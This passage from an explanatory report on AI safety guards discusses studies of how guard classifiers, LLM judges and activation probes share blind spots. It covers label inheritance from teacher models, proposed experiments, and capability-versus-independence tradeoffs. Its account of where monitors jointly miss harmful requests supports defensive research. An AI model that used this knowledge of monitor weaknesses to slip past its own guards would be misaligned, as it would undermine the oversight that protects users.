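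None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a phi distinguishably above that level. In the 15 pairs without the stack's only guard classifier, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value is 0.026 above the average with no safeguard, but the three estimates behind that average differ by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard had a phi of 0.11 or less, largely because the guard let through so few attacks that there was little to correlate.

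Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation among the fifteen pairs, but only 34% when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work with Llama 2 as the protected model. So in both studies, the share of joint failure that difficulty explained depended heavily on how the researchers measured it or on what they tested.

Comparing the safeguards on identical prompts gave a different kind of misleading result. Two of the seven were inactive and blocked none of the 800 prompts, so their failures had a phi of exactly 1. Each also had a phi of 1 when compared with no safeguard at all, so the perfect correlation reflects their inactivity rather than a shared blind spot. The guard classifier blocked 786 of the same prompts.

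Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack directly and compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests, based on the number of requests on which every safeguard had failed. With the guard in place, failures were too rare for a useful comparison, so they also tested the other six safeguards without it. They predicted that 47.3% of attacks on those six would succeed, and 57.3% did. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which tests of one safeguard at a time cannot reveal.

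The guard let through 3% of attempts in the main test and 19% in a second test with a different attack, so a low correlation measured against one attack may not hold against another.

Yang notes that the judges' correlations are about as large as those in the earlier version of the attack study. This similarity is not evidence of a common cause, because the attack can produce correlations of that size with no safeguards present. Yang's own measurements avoid this particular problem because every layer judged the same fixed list of actions.

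### Why neither study isolates a shared source

Yang's judges are prompted general-purpose models. They may have learned from similar text or even from each other's output, but outsiders don't know their training data and so can't rank pairs of judges by how much they share. All the judges also had much the same instructions, which could have made their judgments more alike. The rules come from a different source and work in an entirely different way, and either difference could explain their low correlation with the judges.

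Most of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study share the protected model rather than training data. The stack had only one guard classifier, so there was no pair of guards to compare.

The team trained two of the safeguards on the same pool of examples. Both are probes that read the protected model's internal activations, but at different depths. Their phi was the highest of any pair, both before (0.646) and after (0.268) allowing for difficulty. But neither probe blocked a single attack in the main test, so these figures describe two inactive safeguards. One of the probes also distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It had apparently learned to recognise topics or sources more than harm, and two guards could both learn that mistake from one dataset.

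### The missing experiment

To isolate inheritance, researchers would have to build the guards themselves and vary one source at a time. The smallest full design has two base models, two teachers and two content policies, which makes eight combinations. Each teacher labels the same examples under each policy, and the researchers train both base models on each of the four sets of labels. They should train every combination at least three times with different random seeds, for a total of at least 24 guards, to measure how much results vary by chance. Fewer repeats could mislead. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's work with Llama 2, every pair of safeguards fell below the level with no safeguard after two runs, but a third run made that level too uncertain to use.

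The researchers would then compare joint miss rates between groups of pairs.

| Groups to compare | Held constant | What more joint misses in the first group would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same teacher or different teachers | Same policy, different base models | Guards inherit their teacher's label errors |
| Same policy or different policies | Same teacher, different base models | Guards inherit their policy's omissions |
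| Same base model or different base models | Different teachers and policies | Guards take blind spots from the base model |

The teachers must make different mistakes, and the researchers can check this on a human-labelled sample before they train anything. The base models should also be unrelated to the teachers, since a guard built on a model related to a teacher might share that teacher's tendencies before it is trained on any labels.

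People who had no part in producing the training data should write the test inputs and label them without seeing the teachers' labels. They should record whether each input is harmful as well as whether it breaks each policy.

Different miss rates can also create a false effect of sharing a teacher. Suppose one teacher's students miss 5% of harmful inputs, the other's miss 15%, and all the guards err independently. Two guards with the same teacher would both miss either 0.25% or 2.25% of harmful inputs, depending on the teacher, for an average of 1.25%. Two guards with different teachers would both miss 0.75%. The gap of 0.5 percentage points comes only from one teacher being more lenient. To avoid this, the researchers could adjust each guard's threshold on separate data until all the guards have similar miss rates.

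Difficulty is easier to handle here than in the existing studies. All the guards classify the same inputs, so an input that is hard for every guard adds joint misses to both groups of pairs and cancels out of the comparison. For a stronger check, both teachers could also label the test inputs, though these labels would not be used for scoring. The researchers could then find the harmful inputs that only teacher A marks safe and those that only teacher B marks safe, and match the two sets for difficulty by how often unrelated guards miss them. The invented figures below illustrate two possible outcomes.

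| Outcome | Guards | Misses on A's errors | Misses on B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | A's students | 80% | 20% |
| Inheritance | B's students | 20% | 80% |
| Difficulty only | A's students | 50% | 50% |
| Difficulty only | B's students | 50% | 50% |

Difficulty alone could not make each group of students do worst on its own teacher's errors. The case for inheritance would be strong if this happened and guards with the same teacher also missed more of the same inputs, even with different base models. It would be weak if both groups missed the two teachers' errors about equally often, even though those errors differed. The same check works for policies, using harms that only one policy omits. If guards regularly caught harms missing from their own policy, that would be evidence against policy inheritance.

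The test needs many inputs that guards sometimes miss. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 harmful inputs would produce 43 joint misses for two students of one teacher, and 25 for two students whose separate teachers have half their errors in common. That gap is only slightly larger than chance might produce. With 3,000 inputs, the counts would be 129 and 75, a much clearer difference. The result still might not hold for other teachers, because the test would include only two.

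Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Hakimi and colleagues paid only $28 for GPT-5.2's labels, and many guards are small, so they cost little to run. However, careful human labels for several thousand test inputs would probably cost far more than the teacher models' labels.

### Studies that come close

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers part of this design by comparing two judges that its researchers trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the same procedure but different random seeds. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, so changing the seed did little to make the second judge independent. Choosing judges from different model families did not consistently help either. However, the study did not compare judges trained by different teachers, so it cannot separate the influence of the training data from that of the base model or the task.

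Research on image classifiers has separated the effects of training data and architecture more clearly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two networks with the same architecture but different training sets, and two with different architectures but the same training set. The pair with the same training set made more similar errors. This supports the idea that data can matter more than architecture, although the difference was much larger on some test sets than on others.

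*Trivial or impossible* (2021) offers another explanation for why architecture matters so little. It found that networks with different architectures agreed about as closely as networks that differed only in tiny random variations in the hardware. Most test images were either easy for every network or too hard for all of them, which left few images on which networks could differ. A test of guards could likewise leave few inputs on which guards could differ if its harmful inputs were all either blatant or nearly impossible to recognise.

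For content moderation, the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues already contains much of the missing experiment. It has four base models, two teachers and, for one teacher, two definitions of hostility, which is similar to changing the policy. If the researchers kept each classifier's individual predictions, they could count the errors shared by students of the same teacher and compare them with the errors shared by students of different teachers, without training another model.

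## Tests of ways to make guards' mistakes differ

Developers can try to make guards err differently without first knowing how many shared misses are inherited. Alotaibi and Ahmed list the textbook ways to do this for a group of classifiers: giving each one a different sample of the data, varying how each represents the input, using different kinds of classifier, or penalising agreement during training. None of these methods corrects a label that a teacher consistently gets wrong or fills a gap in the policy. If the guard's policy is adjustable, a developer can add the missing rule, but this helps only as far as the guard applies the rule correctly.

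### Labels on which three models agree

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and S-Eval. The original labels followed different policies, so the team relabelled everything under one list of 15 kinds of harm. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which kinds of harm applied. The team accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both points, which happened for 20,133 conversations (62%). Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

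The method saves a lot of human work and catches any error that at least one of the three models avoids. Using models from different companies probably helps. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, compared models' labels with the majority view of three people. Majority votes by models generally matched the people's view better than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. Satire remained difficult.

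But if all three models mark a dangerous cleaning tip "safe", no person reviews it, so the errors that remain are the ones all three models share. A developer who applied the same rule to the Bengali comments, using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, would have accepted at least 16 of the 46 hateful ones as harmless.

Models can also agree because they have the same instructions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written policies, combined with panels of models, cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Less disagreement is an improvement if the policy is right, but it also means that fewer errors caused by a wrong policy will reach human reviewers.

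*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) treats agreement more cautiously, using unanimous answers only to decide which questions people should check first. On 134 questions (8.9%) in an image test, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the answer key. The key could be wrong in these cases, but the models could also share a mistake. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items to break any real link between the models' answers.

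### A random check of the agreed labels

A developer can look for errors that all three models share by having people label a random sample of the agreed conversations, without showing them the models' answers. If 1% of the agreed labels were wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen conversations would include no wrong label is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. If people find no errors in 300 conversations, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For GuardZoo, this would add only 2.4% to the 12,327 conversations that people already had to label. Mo and colleagues reviewed the annotators' first 200 conversations and then made daily random checks of their work, but they describe no such check of the labels on which the models agreed.

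Even if the sample contained no wrong labels, a blind spot could remain, because the 1% limit allows for about 200 wrong labels among the 20,133 conversations. Suppose 70 of the agreed labels are wrong and all 70 concern one rare kind of harm. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 35% of the time. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 conversations. A developer mainly worried about misses could instead draw the whole sample from conversations that the models agreed were safe.

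The developer would learn more if people found some errors. If they found 15 in the 300, the estimated error rate would be 5%, or about 1,000 wrong labels in the full set. If 12 of the 15 involved friendly but dangerous advice, the developer could search for similar conversations and relabel them.

Some teams already make checks of this kind. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items from a dataset for training guards. One agreed with every label and the other with all but one. If the items were a random sample, the label error rate is below about 2.3% by the first reviewer's judgments and below about 3.7% by the second's, each with 95% confidence. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of how models reason about sound recordings, two people independently reviewed a sample of the items on which two labelling models had agreed. They reached over 95% agreement on where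 the reasoning went wrong.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

IBM used a different rule to choose what people should label for its guard, Granite Guardian. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) began with 7,000 prompts from conversations that Anthropic had published, each paired with a response from one of three models. Three people independently labelled every pair. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.67, for whether a response involved an attempt to manipulate an AI system, to 0.89, for whether a prompt was unethical.

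The team then trained early versions of the guard on these labels and ran them on new pairs. It selected 1,000 of these pairs for human labelling, prioritising those where the guard's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" were closest. The guard had classified 400 of them as unsafe and 600 as safe.

Labelling uncertain cases is an efficient way to improve a guard's judgment of borderline content, but it can't be relied on to find blind spots, because a guard can be confidently wrong. The classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on model labels were very confident in many of their mistakes. IBM's early guard flagged only 409 of 11,000 responses. The team took 600 uncertain cases from those the guard had called safe, which left roughly 10,000 that it had passed with more confidence. Any confident misses would have been among those remaining responses.

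The first 7,000 pairs partly make up for this, because people labelled all of them whatever any model thought. That took 21,000 separate reviews.

| What people label | Errors they can find | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which models disagree, as in GuardZoo | Those that at least one model avoids | Those that all the models share |
| Items with uncertain scores, as in Granite Guardian's second round | Mistakes on borderline content | Confident mistakes |
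| A random sample | Any common kind of mistake | Rare kinds of mistake |

### New examples for known blind spots

Once a developer has found a blind spot, the obvious fix is to train the guard on more examples of the kind it misses. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) tested an early version of this idea on classifiers for other tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

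The team started with a classifier's confident mistakes, some of which they had provoked by altering the text. People or GPT-3.5 suggested what had caused a mistake, guessed at a different weakness that might not have shown up yet, and wrote new labelled examples for both. The team then retrained the classifier with these examples, which amounted to 2% of the original training data.

Confident mistakes fell by an average of 19%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Examples from GPT-3.5 reduced these mistakes by 22% and examples from people by 16%, and using GPT-3.5 cost less than a tenth as much. People did better than GPT-3.5 on some tasks more familiar to them. In a preliminary test, Lippmann and colleagues deliberately created blind spots in a classifier and showed that the method could reduce them.

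The method still left about four fifths of the confident mistakes, and moderation could be harder than judging film reviews. It also needs correct labels to identify mistakes, so it can't repair errors that a guard copied from its teacher if the teacher also labelled the validation data. The model that writes the new examples becomes another teacher, so it can introduce its own gaps.

Developers have since built similar methods into guard training. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) cleans its synthetic examples in several ways, including a search for anomalies in how a model learns them. This can remove bad data, but it may also remove examples written to contradict a guard's usual habits, so developers should check what the filter discards. *Fence* (2026) describes synthetic data for guards that each serve one application. It prioritizes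 examples that resemble the messages the application will receive, and leaves the search for weaknesses mainly to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests this kind of repair on a blind spot that guards share with the protected model. Both rely heavily on explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a guard is most likely to flag requests that the protected model would refuse anyway. Training guards on less explicit versions of harmful requests reduced the problem, but the guards then handled harmless text worse in some respects. The study used only single requests in English, and its results for the least explicit wording rest on 12 requests that the protected model answered.

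### Reading the protected model's activations

Guards can also differ in what they take as input. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. They generated the training data with the same synthetic process used for Anthropic's text classifiers, a process that continues the method of the first Constitutional Classifiers. A larger classifier, also made from Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the data with probabilities of harm.

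They compared the probe with two text classifiers, a small one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third its size. The test contained about 7,000 exchanges by people attacking the system, and the training data included no exchanges by these people. For a fair comparison, they set every classifier and combination to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier and beating the smaller one. The team then combined classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than the two text classifiers did, even though the text pair cost more to run. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers.

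The team chose each pair's weights on the test data, which makes every pair look slightly better than it would on new attacks. However, equal weights were nearly optimal for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing weights this way probably explains little of that pair's success.

The probe adds little computation because the protected model already computes the activations. For a comparable open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token.

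In the production cascade, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores. The table compares the cascade with the earlier two-stage system, which used only text classifiers.

| | Two text classifiers in stages | Probe, then text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the older system of input and output guards | 27.8% | 3.5% |
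| Production queries refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |

The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the production system. At the earlier system's rate, they would be expected to find 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

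The better result on attacks shows that guards can make usefully different mistakes even when their labels come from the same source. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on monitoring AI systems, proves that a second monitor helps only if it can distinguish situations that the first cannot. The probe seems to meet this condition. The protected model computes its activations from the same text that the classifier reads, so in principle the probe has no extra information. But it can use distinctions that the protected model has already computed.

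This kind of difference helps when the labels are right and one guard has failed to learn them, but it can't reveal wrong labels. If the training data marked every request of some dangerous kind as harmless, the probe and the text classifier would both learn to pass such requests, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the error. The test could also miss it, because it covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and relied on language models to judge which answers were harmful.

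### What one dataset cannot supply

The easiest way to get a second guard is to train it on data the developer already has. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove limits on how much this can help. They distinguish two reasons why every classifier trained on one dataset might fail on the same input. Training is partly random, so the runs may have been unlucky, and a different random seed might succeed. Or the dataset may lack the information needed to learn the right answer, in which case another run is unlikely to help.

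Suppose one kind of harmful message makes up a share p of all inputs, and a developer collects N inputs at random. The chance that the dataset contains no message of that kind is

(1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1% and N is 1,000, this chance is about 37%. Any number of guards trained on that dataset could all miss that kind of message. The developer needs about 4,600 inputs to reduce the chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, under any training method, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of joint failure on an input down to γ.

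Separate datasets work much better. If a classifier trained on a random dataset fails on an input with probability q, then k classifiers trained on separate datasets all fail with probability q^k. If q is 20%, the probability that three classifiers all fail is 0.8%.

New random seeds can achieve something similar on a single dataset, but only if the training method is "replicable". This means that with the same seed it almost always gives the same answer about an input, even when it trains on a different sample of data. The seed then determines most of the mistakes, so a new seed is likely to produce different ones. If the answer changes with probability ρ when the sample changes, and q is below one half, the chance that all k classifiers fail is at most

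(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the possible datasets. With a q of 10%, a ρ of 1% and three classifiers, the limit is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But training methods this stable need so much data that Cohen and colleagues usually recommend separate datasets instead.

A developer with a fixed amount of data could therefore split it in half and train one guard on each half. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that two classifiers trained this way can have a lower joint error rate than a single classifier trained on all the data. Each guard may be weaker by itself, but the two share fewer failures. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, classifiers trained on separate records generally failed together less often.

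The proof about splitting the data into halves assumes that every label is correct, but splitting does not remove a teacher's consistent mistakes. Cohen and colleagues warn that when the data has gaps, running several models provides "false security" unless each is trained on independent data.

Mo and colleagues tried dividing the data by subject instead. Their system, RouteGuard, has five small guards that each specialise in an area such as cybersecurity, and a router, another model that decides which guard should examine a message. On harmful actions by AI agents, the specialist scored 94.4 for identifying the right category, compared with 80.6 for a general guard of the same size. Across all categories, though, the largest RouteGuard scored only slightly higher than the best general guard (71.0 against 70.5).

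Specialising may help a guard learn its subject, but it does not give a message five independent checks. If the router classifies a message as safe, none of the specialists examines it. The team also trained and tested the specialists on GuardZoo's labels, so errors that all three labelling models shared would not show up in the results.

### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Privacy rules often prevent a company's staff from reading users' messages, which makes it hard to tell how well a guard is working. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether another model could predict which of a guard's decisions were wrong in *CorrectGuard*. They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attempts to hijack a model and harmless text. For each dataset, they built a predictor from the other 12 and tested it on the one left out.

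The most successful predictors were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows the most accurate version for each guard.

| Guard | Guard's decisions that were correct | Predictor's accuracy | Guard's errors that the predictor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 62% |

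A predictor that always predicted that the guard was right would be correct exactly as often as the guard, so the difference between the first two columns is the gain. The gain was largest for the weakest guard. Predictors that needed less compute followed the same pattern. A small network that used a numerical summary of each message gained 14 points for Granite Guardian but only about one point for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. In a stricter privacy setting, where the network received only a scrambled version of the summary, its results ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of three points.

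With only two possible labels, predicting that a guard is wrong is the same as giving the message the opposite label. The predictor is therefore a second guard that also receives the first guard's verdict. GPT-5.4 may have done well mainly because it is a more capable classifier, rather than because it learned where each guard tends to fail. It can also share a guard's blind spots. Faulkner and colleagues report that their different predictors shared failures, and that GPT-5.4 brought no improvement for Granite Guardian on two datasets.

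The predictors that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. Even the best was off by about 21 percentage points on average. They were more useful for ranking a guard's decisions by reliability. A company that accepted only the decisions the best predictor rated most reliable could keep 24% to 36% of them, depending on the guard, with no more than 10% of those wrong. It would have to send the remaining 64% to 76% to a stronger guard or to people, where the rules allow it.

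### Capability or independence

Given these results, developers face a tradeoff when choosing a guard. A guard close to the protected model in capability and origin is likely to interpret more of its input correctly, including technical language and unusual phrasing. A guard from an independent source may make different mistakes, but if it is weaker, it will also miss more.

Overall miss rate is a poor basis for choosing a guard, because the protected model's safety training already blocks many harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* recommends reporting how many harmful requests a guard catches among those the protected model would answer.

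In an invented example, the protected model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. A closely related guard misses 50, but its misses correlate with the model's at a phi of 0.4. By the formula for joint misses, the guard misses 31 of the 100 requests that the model answers. The developer could instead choose an independent guard, whose misses are uncorrelated with the model's. The table shows two such choices.

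| Pair of candidates | Guard | Missed, out of all 1,000 | Missed, out of the 100 answered | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong independent guard available | Related | 50 | 31 | 3.1% |
| | Independent | 200 | 20 | **2.0%** |
| Only a weak independent guard available | Related | 50 | 31 | **3.1%** |
| | Independent | 400 | 40 | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the independent guard is the better choice even though it misses four times as many requests overall. In the second, it misses too many for its independence to compensate. A fully independent guard is the better choice only if it misses less than 31% of harmful requests.

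Full independence is hard to achieve, and even a small correlation can erase its advantage. If the stronger independent guard's misses had a phi of 0.1 with the protected model's, the joint miss rate would rise from 2.0% to 3.2%, slightly worse than the related guard's. In Yang's study, even judges from different companies had a phi of at least 0.33 when "review" verdicts counted as misses, although separately built guards might be less correlated. Only the rule layer came close to independence, and it missed many harmful actions of the kinds its rules did not target.

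The results from Cunningham and colleagues favour guards close to the protected model, since a probe on that model's activations is as close as a guard can get. But they did not compare the probe with an equally capable guard from another company, so we don't know whether an independent guard would have done better still. Their test also can't detect label errors shared by the probe and the text classifiers. If a developer suspects such errors, a guard with a different teacher is more useful than the joint miss rate would suggest on a test labelled by the original teacher.

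A developer can compare the candidates by running them on harmful requests that the protected model answers, using independent human labels. The thresholds should make each candidate block the same share of harmless messages, because otherwise a guard could miss fewer harmful requests just by flagging more of everything. Telling the first pair apart would take more than 100 such requests, since the difference between 31 misses and 20 is only a little larger than chance might produce.
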